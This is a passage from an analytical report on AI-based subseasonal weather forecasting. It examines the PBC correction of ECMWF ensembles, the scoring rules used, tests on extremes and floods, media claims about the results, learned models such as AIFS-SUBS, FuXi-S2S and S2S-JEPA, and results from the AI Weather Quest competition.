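The scoring rule may also favour raw forecasts in dry places. Guan and colleagues exclude cells where at least four-fifths of past weeks had no precipitation, but keep cells where, for example, a quarter of weeks were dry. In such a cell the lowest threshold is zero. Precipitation can't be below zero, so O(1) and the share of raw ensemble members below the threshold are both always 0. Climatology still gives the lowest bin a 20% probability, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to its error every week. A raw forecast that did no better than climatology at the other three thresholds would therefore have a skill of about 0.06. In a cell where half of all weeks are dry, the lowest two thresholds are zero, and a raw forecast that did no better than climatology at the other two would score about 0.33.

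Debiased ECMWF loses this advantage wherever the model produces a little drizzle in its driest weeks, because the model's own threshold is then above zero. PBC keeps it because both of its components use observed thresholds for precipitation. Some of PBC's lead over debiased ECMWF may therefore come from semi-arid regions and dry seasons. This can't explain the whole result, because PBC improved 98% of cells and many of them are too wet to have this problem.

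### Persistence++ does most of the work

Guan and colleagues also scored the two components separately. Persistence++, the regression on the forecast, climatology and recent weather, beat debiased ECMWF on every target except week-4 pressure. Debias++, which subtracts the average gap between forecast and observed probabilities, improved on raw ECMWF for every target but added less. This is expected, because the routine correction already removes much of that gap. Persistence++ can also weaken the forecast's signal.

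Reducing an exaggerated signal can raise the score a good deal without adding any information about the weather. For example, if the true odds for the five bins are 15, 17.5, 20, 22.5 and 25%, the earlier forecast of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% departs from 20% per bin in the right direction but twice as far as it should. Its expected skill is zero because the overconfidence lowers the score as much as the correct direction raises it. Halving the departures raises the expected skill to 0.02. Near-zero precipitation skill in debiased ECMWF is therefore compatible with a real but exaggerated signal.

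The same arithmetic applies to temperature. If an ensemble's departures from climatology are about one and a half times too large, scaling them down raises its skill by 30%, which is within the range PBC achieved. The published comparison covers Persistence++ only as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of scaling down the signal from the effects of recent weather and the updated climatology.

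For week-4 pressure, the regression failed to beat its own input, the debiased ECMWF forecast, in the test. It can't do worse than that input on its training data, so what it learned did not carry over well enough to new weeks.

Averaging the two components itself adds some skill. If they differ by 10 percentage points at each of the four thresholds, the average has an RPS 0.01 lower than the mean of their separate scores, which raises skill by about 0.012. If they differ by five points, skill rises by only 0.003. Averaging could therefore account for much of the gain in weeks when the components disagree strongly, but very little when they roughly agree.

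### Forecasting the most extreme weeks

Judah Cohen told Winn that better forecasts of extreme events may matter most to society. Guan and colleagues initially defined an extreme as a week in the top or bottom fifth of the historical range, so a place has about ten unusually warm and ten unusually cold weeks a year. For week 4, PBC raised the debiased ECMWF model's skill at predicting these events by 44–54% for temperature, 35–95% for pressure and more than 100% for precipitation.

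The revised version uses the top and bottom 5%, or between two and three weeks a year at each end. Each forecast gives a probability F that the event will happen, and O is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, and the Brier skill score compares its total with that of climatology:

BSS = 1 − (total of (F − O)² for the forecast) ÷ (total of (F − O)² for climatology)

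The RPS of a five-bin forecast is the sum of four Brier scores, one for each threshold. For the 5% events in week 4, PBC did better in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature.

Skill scores for rare events are low even when the forecasts are informative. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives half of all weeks no chance of extreme cold and the other half a 10% chance, instead of the usual 5%. This would help a gas supplier by halving the number of weeks to worry about, but the skill score would be only 0.05.

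The 5% test also has less data for each place. Only about 47 of the 939 target dates should fall in the bottom 5% of a given cell, and because the weeks overlap, these amount to roughly 23 separate weeks. The threshold is also uncertain. If it comes from the same 100 observed values as the quintiles, which cover five overlapping weeks from each of 20 years, one severe cold spell could supply the five lowest values. The global average is much more reliable than the result for any one place.

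### What the flood test measures

Guan and colleagues tested the forecasts on actual disasters using a catalogue from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, which records each flood's location, start date and alert level. In the April version of their paper, they checked whether the forecasts predicted precipitation in the top fifth for 543 floods from 2022 to 2024. Raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts often scored below climatology for the weeks of these floods, while PBC had positive skill in all three years.

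The revised version extends the catalogue from January 2016 to May 2026 and raises the threshold to the top 5% of precipitation. It includes 2,435 floods for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4. At each lead time, 88 of these had an orange or red alert, which the paper counts as severe.

The test measures heavy precipitation around a flood, not the flood itself. For each event, the researchers score every grid cell in a box that extends 10 degrees from the flood's centre in each direction. The box is about 2,200 km from north to south and, near the equator, larger than India. A forecast can therefore score well by predicting heavy rain in the wider region, even if it misses the flooded area. The scored week begins on the day the flood starts, so it can exclude earlier rain that caused the flood.

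Another problem is that the test includes only weeks with floods. Suppose that in those weeks, 15% of the cells in a typical box have precipitation in the top 5%. A forecaster who gives every cell in the world a 10% chance every week would have a skill of about 0.05 in the flood test, but about −0.05 over all weeks, because most of the warnings would be false alarms. A method could therefore appear to predict floods just by raising the probability of heavy rain everywhere. PBC's gains in precipitation extremes over all 939 dates count against this explanation of its flood results, since that test penalises false alarms.

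With 88 severe floods, researchers can test only roughly whether PBC helps on average. If the results vary as much from flood to flood as they do in the full catalogue, the uncertainty in the average is about five times as large as for the full catalogue. There may also be fewer than 88 independent cases, because one wet spell can cause several floods whose boxes overlap. The significance test for floods resamples events individually, whereas the test for the main results keeps neighbouring dates together. The sample has about eight severe floods a year worldwide, too few to tell whether PBC works better for monsoon floods than for winter storms, or in one country than in another.

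### The cold outbreak of December 2025

Guan and colleagues also describe one successful week-4 temperature forecast, which the team submitted to the AI Weather Quest on 20 November 2025. It predicted a mid-December cold outbreak in the eastern United States that debiased ECMWF missed. The forecast came from MicroDuet, which for temperature averages PBC-corrected ECMWF with PBC-corrected PoET, so the success can't be attributed to PBC-corrected ECMWF alone.

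The team could not have adjusted this forecast afterwards, and it drew wide media attention before the event. That makes it better evidence than a case chosen from old forecasts once the outcome was known. But one cold week is still weak evidence that a probability forecast is accurate. If the forecast had put the chance of a week in the coldest fifth at 40%, twice the climatological chance, one such week would give odds of only 2 to 1 in favour of the forecast over climatology. Five such successes in a row would give odds of 32 to 1.

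It is also unclear how many comparable warnings failed. At the European Geosciences Union's 2026 meeting, Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues (2026) presented several winter extremes in the eastern United States and Europe as successful predictions in *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, but their abstract gives no count of false alarms or missed events. The scores over hundreds of weeks include both, so they are a better guide to how often to expect a warning to come true.

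The reason for the success is also uncertain. MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather*, from January 2026, credits the winning model with combining machine learning and Cohen's Arctic indicators, such as October snow cover in Siberia and the stability of the polar vortex. The paper does not list these indicators among PBC's inputs. PoET takes many variables from ECMWF's forecast, so it could respond to predicted Arctic conditions, but Cohen's October snow indicator is also not a separate input to PoET. Cohen may well have used the indicators to interpret the forecast or to judge how much to trust it. The January article still treated the cold surge as unconfirmed, and Cohen wanted to see whether the method would perform as well over several seasons.

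### Did PBC double forecasting accuracy?

Winn claims that accuracy doubled relative to a gold-standard model. Guan and colleagues use that term for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but the doubling in their abstract is relative to the learned model AIFS-SUBS. The competition team, MicroEnsemble, makes a third comparison on its page *AI Weather Quest*, claiming that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF.

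PBC improves ECMWF's temperature and pressure skill by at most 37%, so it could double the average over all six targets only if precipitation skill rose a lot. Debiased ECMWF averages just under 0.06 if its precipitation skill is zero. Given the temperature and pressure gains, PBC would need a precipitation score of about 0.12 in both weeks to double that average. That would be close to its best scores for temperature and pressure, and seems unlikely because precipitation is the hardest of the three to predict.

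Percentage gains in skill also depend heavily on the baseline. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is a gain of 200%, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 is a gain of 20%, although both remove the same amount of error relative to climatology. The team's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, also titled *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, reports gains of 70–80% for precipitation and over 200% for temperature and pressure, but doesn't give the baseline scores. Those figures can't refer to the same comparison as the 16–37% gains over debiased ECMWF. Raw ECMWF's temperature and pressure scores were below zero in the nine-year test, and a percentage gain over a negative baseline has no clear meaning.

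Even a real doubling of skill would not make a forecast right twice as often. The table is based on the earlier type of forecast, with probabilities that rise in equal steps from the coldest bin to the warmest and are taken to be correct.

| Skill score | Total error compared with climatology | How often the most likely bin is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 31% |
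| 0.20 | 80% | 36% |

Doubling the skill from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the total error by about 5%, and the bin forecast as most likely is correct in 31% of weeks instead of 28%. On the same assumptions, an increase from 0.10 to 0.126, like PBC's for temperature, raises this hit rate from 31.1% to 32.5%. Real forecasts favor one bin strongly in some weeks and hardly at all in others, so their hit rates will differ, but the changes are about this size. An energy company that makes the same decision every week in many places could benefit from them, while someone planning a single outdoor event next month would barely notice.

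Winn also claims that forecasts now beat climatology for the first time. That is too broad, because debiased ECMWF forecasts already beat it for temperature and pressure. A more defensible claim is that PBC beat climatology for all three variables at both lead times, which neither raw nor debiased ECMWF forecasts did.

### Weeks 5 and 6 remain untested

Several news organisations described the result as a six-week forecast. Paul's (2026) article in Popular Science is headlined *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks in advance* makes a similar claim, and Gizmodo's *Forget the 10-Day Forecast* refers to better warnings of extreme weather up to six weeks ahead. Winn also gives the range as two to six weeks.

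Guan and colleagues scored only days 19 to 32 (weeks 3 and 4), half of the period from two to six weeks ahead. The tests of extremes and floods also stop at day 32. ECMWF's ensemble runs to day 46, so the team could also train and test PBC on week 5 (days 33–39) and week 6 (days 40–46).

PBC may help there, but its scores for weeks 3 and 4 don't show by how much. The forecast signal generally weakens with lead time, and a correction can't replace it once it is gone. Without a signal, Persistence++ should stay close to climatology, but Debias++ would keep all of the ensemble's variation, including the part due to chance. Even an unbiased ensemble with no signal would have an expected skill of about −0.01 with 101 independent members, or about −0.02 with 51, because the share of members in each bin varies at random.

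A corrected forecast for week 6 could therefore improve on debiased ECMWF by a large percentage and still give users almost no information beyond the historical odds. It could also be "reliable" in the technical sense that events forecast at 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Climatology usually comes close to that standard already, so a useful six-week forecast would also have to identify which weeks are likely to differ from normal.

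## How do fully learned models forecast several weeks ahead, and how well do they do?

Fully learned models make their own forecasts, whereas PBC can only correct a forecast from another model. Researchers have tested several fully learned models out to week 6, further than the published tests of PBC. The best are now roughly as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week 3 or 4 onwards. Others break down within days when run past the range they were designed for.

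### How errors build up

Most learned models forecast in steps of six or 24 hours. After the first few steps, the network works only from its own output.

Small errors can add up over many steps. If a network adds 0.05 °C of false warming at one place each day and nothing removes the excess heat, the forecast there is 1 °C too warm after 20 days. If the simulated atmosphere instead loses a tenth of the excess each day, the error levels off near 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.5 °C.

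Moving weather systems cause another kind of error, which *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes for the ECMWF model from which AIFS-SUBS was developed. The network predicts the change over the next step and adds it to the current state. To move a storm, it has to erase the storm from its old position and redraw it in the new one. If it doesn't erase the storm completely, a faint copy remains and affects the next step. Lang and colleagues reduced this error by smoothing the current state onto a grid with cells about 300 km wide before adding the predicted change.

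Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine learned models for two simulated years. Several "blew up", meaning that the extreme values somewhere on the globe started to grow exponentially. This began on day 8 or 9 in FourCastNet, on day 10 for wind in FuXi, and on day 16 for mid-level pressure patterns in ECMWF's original AIFS. The other six stayed stable for the first six weeks, and four of them (Aurora, SFNO, Pangu and DLESyM) for the full two years. In AIFS and GraphCast, the instability began as excess small-scale detail and spread to larger scales.

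A stable forecast can still have no skill. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora and AIFS from the weather of 1 January but set the date input to 1 June. Within days, both forecasts had moved to June conditions. The date helps these networks produce realistic weather for months, but it only provides information about what is normal for the season. A subseasonal forecast must predict how a particular week will differ from normal.

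### What the next day's weather can teach

Networks are usually trained to predict the next step accurately, and slow influences have little effect on that accuracy. Suppose dry soil warms a place by 0.05 °C a day and a network misses this. If the typical error of a one-day forecast is 1 °C, the missed warming raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.0025, or 0.25%. Training therefore does little to correct the omission, although the missed warming could accumulate to 1 °C by day 20.

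Lehmann and colleagues found a related gap between short and long forecasts when they trained small versions of Aurora. The next-step error fell steadily during training. The accuracy of the seasonal cycle over a four-year run also tended to improve, but erratically, and it correlated only moderately with the next-step error. Better short forecasts therefore do not guarantee better long ones, although a realistic seasonal cycle is not the same as skill in week 4.

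Squared error causes a further problem when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm's path will leave a place either 2 °C warmer or 2 °C colder than normal, with equal odds. A network that always predicts normal weather has a squared error of 4. One that picks one of the two outcomes is right half the time and 4 °C wrong the other half, so its average squared error is 8. Training therefore favours the normal forecast, even though normal weather never occurs. Over many steps, forecasts from networks trained this way become blurred. Running such a network several times to make an ensemble also tends to give forecasts that are too alike.

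### How AIFS-SUBS works

ECMWF adapted AIFS-SUBS from its medium-range learned model, lengthening the time step from six hours to 24. The new model reaches the end of week 6 in 42 steps, so it feeds its own output back in far less often. Six-hour steps would require 168 over the same 42 days, although Schloer and colleagues give the number as about 240.

The experiments with Aurora give some support for longer steps. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions with steps of six and 24 hours, on grids of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees. None became unstable in four simulated years. Both 24-hour versions kept an accurate seasonal cycle throughout, while the six-hour versions drifted from it after 244 and 381 days. The 24-hour version on the coarse grid had the smallest seasonal error. AIFS-SUBS has a similar setup, with daily steps and a grid of about one degree. On the fine grid, however, the 24-hour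 version built up more excess small-scale detail than the six-hour one.

Daily steps prevent AIFS-SUBS from representing the daily cycle of heating and cooling, because the model receives the state of the atmosphere at only one time of day. Schloer and colleagues hope to return to six-hour steps or to predict daily averages.

Each step follows the formula

state(t + 24 h) = state(t) + f(state(t), state(t − 24 h), noise)

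Here f is a neural network with about 230 million parameters. The state one day earlier gives it information about how the weather has been changing. The noise consists of about 44,000 random numbers, which a small trained network converts into adjustments to each of the main network's 16 central layers. Each ensemble member receives different noise, so members that start from the same weather gradually diverge. Training determines how the noise affects the forecast, and the network can learn to spread its members more when the weather is less certain.

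To train this behaviour, ECMWF runs four members at a time and scores them together with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

score = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

Lower scores are better. In the storm example, four members that all predict normal weather score 2. If two members predict +2 °C and two predict −2 °C, their average distance to the outcome is still 2, but the average distance between pairs is 2.67, which lowers the score to 0.67. This time, training favours members that represent the two real possibilities over members that all predict the average.

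If three of the four members are exactly right, the fourth can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues fixed this in AIFS-CRPS by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which includes each member's zero distance from itself when averaging the distances between members, and so rewards an outlying member less for adding spread. They call the result "almost fair", and AIFS-SUBS uses the same type of score.

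ECMWF also added levels high in the stratosphere, where sudden warmings happen. The added levels improved scores for the middle and lower atmosphere in the northern winter by 1–2%, but made little difference in other regions and seasons. ECMWF left out humidity at the upper levels because ERA5's values there made the forecasts worse.

AIFS-SUBS also predicts the thermal radiation that leaves the top of the atmosphere. High, cold cloud tops emit less of it than warm ground or ocean, so low values over the tropics show where the MJO's deep thunderstorms are. The model has no separate ocean or land component, even though slow changes in the ocean and land account for much of what can be predicted several weeks ahead.

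### Training and the five missing years

ECMWF first trained the network to predict a single day, then fine-tuned it on forecasts of three consecutive days. Training on longer sequences did not improve the scores. ECMWF trained one version, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, only on ERA5, and the other, AIFS-SUBS, on both ERA5 and the analyses it uses to start its daily forecasts. Including those analyses prepares AIFS-SUBS for real-time use, because they differ slightly from ERA5.

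Schloer and colleagues trained their model on data from 1979–2024 but left out 2007–2011 for testing. They chose that period because it includes an El Niño, a strong La Niña and several sudden stratospheric warmings. A longer test would have been more reliable but left fewer recent years for training, and recent data matter more in a warming climate.

The training data come from years both before and after the test years. Knowing how warm the world was in 2006 and 2012 makes it easier to estimate what was normal in 2009, but a forecaster in 2009 would have had only the earlier data. The test is therefore a weaker guide to future performance than one whose test years all come after the training years.

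### Smaller biases, similar skill

Schloer and colleagues compared 10-member AIFS-SUBS forecasts from five start dates a month with hindcasts from the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model. AIFS-SUBS had smaller biases for most variables from week 1 to week 6, particularly in the tropics, where most were more than 5% smaller. But its biases were larger than the IFS's for pressure patterns about 5.5 km above the tropics.

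They then removed each model's average error and compared how well the two predicted departures from normal. From week 3 on, most of AIFS-SUBS's advantage disappeared. In the Northern Hemisphere, the two models had similar skill. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS remained better in the stratosphere, but its forecasts of temperature near the ground were notably worse in weeks 5 and 6. Its lack of an ocean component may be one reason. Schloer and colleagues expect that adding ocean and land components will most improve forecasts of surface weather over land and in the tropics.

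Lang and colleagues found a similar result in 2024 with AIFS-CRPS, which beat the IFS before bias correction and was competitive with it afterwards. Because forecasting centres routinely correct the IFS's biases, AIFS-SUBS's smaller biases help users less than the comparison of uncorrected forecasts suggests.

The MJO results were better. Researchers often call an MJO forecast skilful while its correlation with observations stays above 0.5. AIFS-SUBS stayed above this threshold for 33 days, and the IFS for 25, when forecasting the part of the MJO measured through thermal radiation. On the full index, which also includes tropical winds, AIFS-SUBS was at least as good as the IFS, but its lead in the probability score was not statistically significant after day 12. The eight-day gain therefore applies more to the location and strength of tropical rainfall than to the MJO as a whole. Five years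 contain few independent MJO episodes, and Schloer and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the period.

Both models weaken the MJO as the forecast goes on, but AIFS-SUBS weakens it less, which accounts for part of the improvement. In a forecast from 19 January 2010 included in ECMWF's announcement of the model, the MJO fades too quickly in the IFS, while AIFS-SUBS follows it more closely from the western Pacific towards Africa. In a companion test with AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, the MJO also shifted tropical storm activity much as it does in reality, although the model missed an observed increase in the South Pacific.

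The most striking case is the sudden stratospheric warming of January 2009. In forecasts from 13 January, half of AIFS-SUBS's members predicted that the winds around the polar vortex would reverse, and no IFS member did. The winds reversed on 24 January, only 11 days later, which is too short a lead time to count as subseasonal. Ten members are also a small sample. If each member had a 20% chance of predicting the reversal, all ten would still miss it about one time in nine.

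Over all the winters in the test, the two models were much more alike. AIFS-SUBS's members produced 112 warmings and the IFS's produced 98, and about half of the warmings in each had a strong effect on surface weather. The learned model therefore creates such events at a realistic rate, but these counts don't measure how well it predicts the real ones, of which the test years contained only four.

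ECMWF's experimental real-time forecasts, announced on 4 December 2026, will provide more evidence. The centre publishes the charts, and anyone can download the trained model. According to the announcement, 45 ensemble members predicted a November stratospheric warming 17 days ahead. A forecast from 29 November favours a Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal in most of Europe, though ECMWF stresses that this is a shift in the odds.

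### FuXi-S2S and the value of learned noise

Learned models were not always this competitive. A 2021 ensemble by Jonathan Weyn (later a co-author of the PBC paper) and others was, according to Schloer and colleagues, one of the first global learned systems at this range. It had some skill beyond two weeks, but less than physics-based models.

That changed in 2024, when Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced FuXi-S2S in *A machine learning model that outperforms conventional global subseasonal forecast models*. The model forecasts daily averages for 42 days and was trained on 72 years of ERA5 data. In tests on 2017–2021, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for precipitation and outgoing thermal radiation, and it predicted the MJO skillfully out to 36 days, compared with 30 for ECMWF.

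The main innovation of FuXi-S2S was how it creates an ensemble. It varies the network's internal description of the weather rather than the starting conditions, and it learns from past data how large these variations should be in each situation. When the developers replaced the learned variations with fixed random noise, skill for the MJO fell from 36 days to 22. This 14-day drop is more than twice the model's lead over ECMWF, so FuXi-S2S would have done worse than ECMWF without a good way of representing uncertainty.

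The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) suggests that a more realistic MJO helps explain the better precipitation forecasts. It also cites Pakistan's 2022 floods, where FuXi-S2S predicted the extreme rainfall earlier than ECMWF's system did, though this is a single case.

### Predicting a summary of the weather

AIFS-SUBS and FuXi-S2S both learn to predict detailed maps. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), of the National University of Singapore, argue in *S2S-JEPA* that this wastes much of a network's capacity on details that nobody can predict several weeks ahead. They instead trained a model to predict an abstract summary of each future week.

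One network, the encoder, summarizes a week of 79 atmospheric, land and ocean variables as a large set of numbers. Another network, the predictor, uses this summary to predict the next week's summary. Training compares the prediction with the encoder's summary of what actually happened that week. The encoder can leave unpredictable details of the weather out of its summaries, so the predictor isn't penalized for missing them.

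The encoder could learn to give every week the same summary, which would make the predictor always right but the forecast worthless. To help prevent this, the predictor has to match summaries from a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

After learning to predict one week ahead, the predictor trains on its own output for six weekly steps. Other networks then convert the summaries into temperature, pressure and precipitation and generate a 50-member ensemble. These networks do not affect what the summaries contain.

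Dong and Mengaldo trained S2S-JEPA on data from 1979–2018 and tested it on 102 later start dates, from December 2023 to November 2025. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal, with the mean of ECMWF's 101-member ensemble for comparison.

| Variable | Model | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | S2S-JEPA | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.238 | 0.230 |
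| | ECMWF | 0.349 | 0.244 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Sea-level pressure | S2S-JEPA | 0.335 | 0.304 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| | ECMWF | 0.467 | 0.338 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Precipitation | S2S-JEPA | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.150 |
| | ECMWF | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.161 |

ECMWF was clearly better in week 3. For temperature, S2S-JEPA matched it in week 4 and was significantly better in weeks 5 and 6. These weeks start a few days earlier than those of the AI Weather Quest. Week 3 in this table covers days 15–21 instead of 19–25, so it is easier to forecast than week 3 in the PBC tests.

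The advantage in weeks 5 and 6 is real but small. A correlation of 0.238 means that the forecasts account for about 6% of the variation in weekly temperature, and a correlation of 0.202 means about 4%. S2S-JEPA's skill hardly falls from week 4 to week 6, which suggests it comes mostly from slowly changing influences such as ocean temperatures. A two-year test covers only a few independent swings in these influences, so the model could do better or worse in other years.

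Dong and Mengaldo also calculated a version of the RPSS that does not penalise small ensembles. For temperature, they first removed the long-term warming trend. S2S-JEPA scored significantly higher than ECMWF for temperature in week 6 (0.043 against 0.031) and for precipitation in weeks 5 and 6. In week 6, its precipitation score was 0.015 and ECMWF's was 0.005, so neither forecast was much better than climatology. ECMWF scored higher for pressure in all four weeks.

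### Which training aim works better?

Dong and Mengaldo tested their argument by training a second model to predict the weather maps themselves. It had the same main networks, data and training budget as the first. The table gives correlations averaged over the three variables.

| What the model learned to predict | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, one week ahead | 0.620 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
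| Weather maps, one week ahead | 0.647 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Summary, then practice to week 6 | 0.609 | 0.271 | 0.219 |
| Weather maps, then practice to week 6 | 0.623 | 0.194 | 0.120 |

The model that predicted maps was better in week 1 and much worse from week 3, whether or not it was trained on longer forecasts. This is good evidence that the best training target for week 1 is not the best for week 6, but it doesn't show that training on summaries would beat the training method used for AIFS-SUBS. The map model predicted all seven days of the following week at once and was trained to give a single best estimate. AIFS-SUBS predicts one day at a time and is trained with a probability score, which doesn't favour a blurred average.

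AIFS-SUBS also matched the IFS, although it was never trained on forecasts longer than three days. Training on short forecasts must therefore teach a network more about later weeks than the example of dry soil suggests. One explanation is that some slow phenomena change visibly from day to day. The MJO lasts for weeks, but its rain and winds move a little every day, and a network that learns this movement accurately can follow it for a month. The small daily effect of dry soil or a warm ocean is harder to learn from short forecasts.

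A forecaster could also avoid repeated steps. *TianQuan-S2S* (2025) describes a system with separate models for 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 45 days ahead, each of which makes its forecast in one jump, so errors can't build up from step to step. Dong and Mengaldo expected direct forecasts to work better than steps and trained a separate version of their own network for each week. These versions were slightly better than the stepping model in week 1 but worse from week 2, with a correlation of 0.187 in week 6 instead of 0.219. They attribute this to each version learning from only one kind of example, while a stepping model learns from every pair of consecutive weeks.

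### Are learned models worse at long range?

Winn's claim that AI models are "even worse than dynamical models at longer time ranges" is not true in general. Results from AIFS-SUBS and FuXi-S2S contradict it, as does a test of two models designed mainly for shorter forecasts. The claim was a fair description of the early learned systems, and it still applies to weather models that become unstable in the second or third week. S2S-JEPA also did worse than ECMWF in week 3.

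*Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Peings, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's SFNO-HENS and Google's NeuralGCM. SFNO-HENS is fully learned, and one of its developers, Ankur Mahesh, co-authored the study. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. The researchers ran 447 hindcasts with each model, starting between October and March from 2004 to 2023, and compared them with ECMWF's.

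All three models predicted winter pressure patterns over the north-eastern Pacific and western North America about equally well, with correlations of about 0.5 in week 3 and 0.2 in week 5. Many of the test years were also training years for the learned components, which could have favoured the two models that use them. When Peings and colleagues used only 2020–2023, after both models' training periods, the two models' correlations fell by about 0.1. ECMWF's fell by a similar amount, so those years were probably harder to predict.

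SFNO-HENS was occasionally unstable. The researchers discarded 329 of its 25,926 individual forecasts, or 1.3%, because they developed impossible values, including temperatures below absolute zero. Forecasters can easily detect and remove such failures, but they would need to do so regularly because each ensemble contains 58 individual forecasts.

The three studies that measured MJO skill used different indices, seasons and years, so the table only supports comparisons within each row.

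| Model | Part of the MJO measured | Test period | Days of skill | ECMWF's days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi-S2S | Winds and thermal radiation | 2017–2021 | 36 | 30 |
| AIFS-SUBS | Thermal radiation only | 2007–2011 | 33 | 25 |
| SFNO-HENS | Winds only | October–March, 2004–2023 | 33 | 31 |
| NeuralGCM | Winds only | October–March, 2004–2023 | 31 | 31 |

None of the four models did worse than ECMWF, but Peings and colleagues warn against giving much weight to differences of a day or two. They also found that the MJO weakened faster in ECMWF's average forecast over the first ten days, as Schloer and colleagues found with the IFS.

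Better MJO forecasts have not yet led to clearly better forecasts outside the tropics. SFNO-HENS and NeuralGCM kept the MJO closer to its real strength than ECMWF did, but were no better at predicting the North Pacific in week 3. AIFS-SUBS gained eight days of skill for tropical rainfall but did not improve in the Northern Hemisphere. The MJO affects distant weather through waves in the atmosphere. Slight errors in the forecast winds over the North Pacific can send those waves along a different path and change where the model predicts rain in western North America.

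## Which route scored better when both forecast in real time?

Correcting a physics-based forecast worked better than replacing it in the first two seasons of the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts before the weather happens. MicroDuet, which applies learned corrections to ECMWF's ensemble, won both seasons. The best fully learned entries did about as well as debiased ECMWF and clearly beat it only for precipitation. In the third season, MicroDuet's team had a problem with its input data and was not among the top scorers.

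### How the competition works

According to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, each forecast starts on a Thursday. Teams may use any data dated up to 00:00 UTC that day, even if they arrive later, and must submit by the end of Sunday. For a forecast that starts on 12 November 2026, week 3 runs from 30 November to 6 December and week 4 from 7 to 13 December. ECMWF publishes the scores on 18 December. The Sunday deadline helps teams that rely on physics-based subseasonal forecasts, which reach them two days late. It also means that week 3 is only 15 days away when submissions close.

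Teams can forecast temperature, sea-level pressure, precipitation or all three, and can enter up to three models. They may rework their models between the 13-week seasons but should change them as little as possible during a season. ECMWF calculates the RPSS using ERA5T, a version of ERA5 produced in near real time.

Only teams that submit all three variables every week appear in the overall season ranking. Similar competitions allow one missed week, but ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026) records that the organisers could not introduce such a rule in the first year. In autumn 2025, 13 of the 35 participating teams qualified, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025).

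Nobody can train a model or choose its settings on weather that has not happened yet, so real-time forecasting is a stricter test than most of those described so far. But teams entered 60 models in the first season, and some would have scored well by chance, so a second win is much better evidence of skill than a first.

### What MicroDuet combines

The team, MicroEnsemble, entered three models. StillLearning is ECMWF's ensemble corrected with PBC, Huracan is the ensemble corrected with PoET, and MicroDuet draws on both methods. For each variable and lead time, Guan and colleagues compared PBC-corrected ECMWF, PBC-corrected PoET and an equal average of the two, and used whichever had scored best in 2024. The choice was the same for both weeks:

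| Variable | Forecast used in MicroDuet |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Average of PBC-corrected ECMWF and PBC-corrected PoET |
| Precipitation | PBC-corrected ECMWF only |
| Sea-level pressure | PBC-corrected PoET only |

All of MicroDuet's forecasts start from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but it combines PBC and PoET only for temperature. Its precipitation forecasts don't use PoET, so their scores are the most direct real-time test of PBC. The team used the 2024 scores to choose the combination, so those scores aren't a fair test of it, but the 2025 competition is.

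### Autumn 2025: first on all six targets

MicroDuet came first for every variable in both weeks. It beat the 34 other teams, the debiased ensembles of six forecasting centres (ECMWF and the national centres of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan), a combined ensemble of all six, and three versions of ECMWF's learned model. CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came second in the overall ranking. Only five models had a positive average score in both weeks.

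MicroDuet's lead was largest for precipitation, where it scored 0.06–0.07 and all six centres scored below zero. Its real-time score is close to PBC's score in the nine-year test, which was triple raw ECMWF's 0.023. The similarity is good evidence that the earlier result did not depend on knowing the outcomes.

At least some of the six centres' precipitation forecasts contained a signal, despite their negative scores. The combined ensemble scored above zero, with about half of MicroDuet's skill in week 3 and a third in week 4. Averaging can reduce noise and overconfidence, but it can't create a signal that none of the six had. Noise lowers the scores of small ensembles most, and one with 20 members and no signal would score about −0.05. Noise may therefore explain some of the centres' poor results, and a larger ensemble or a correction would reduce it.

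### Winter 2025–26: a simple correction came close

MicroDuet again had the best overall score in both weeks in winter. Guan and colleagues report that it was the only model to beat the six-centre ensemble for all three variables, though they claim first place for each variable only in autumn. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists six other teams that beat climatology, out of 18 that qualified for the ranking. According to an ECMWF press release on EurekAlert!, MicroEnsemble was "just above" the runner-up, LP.

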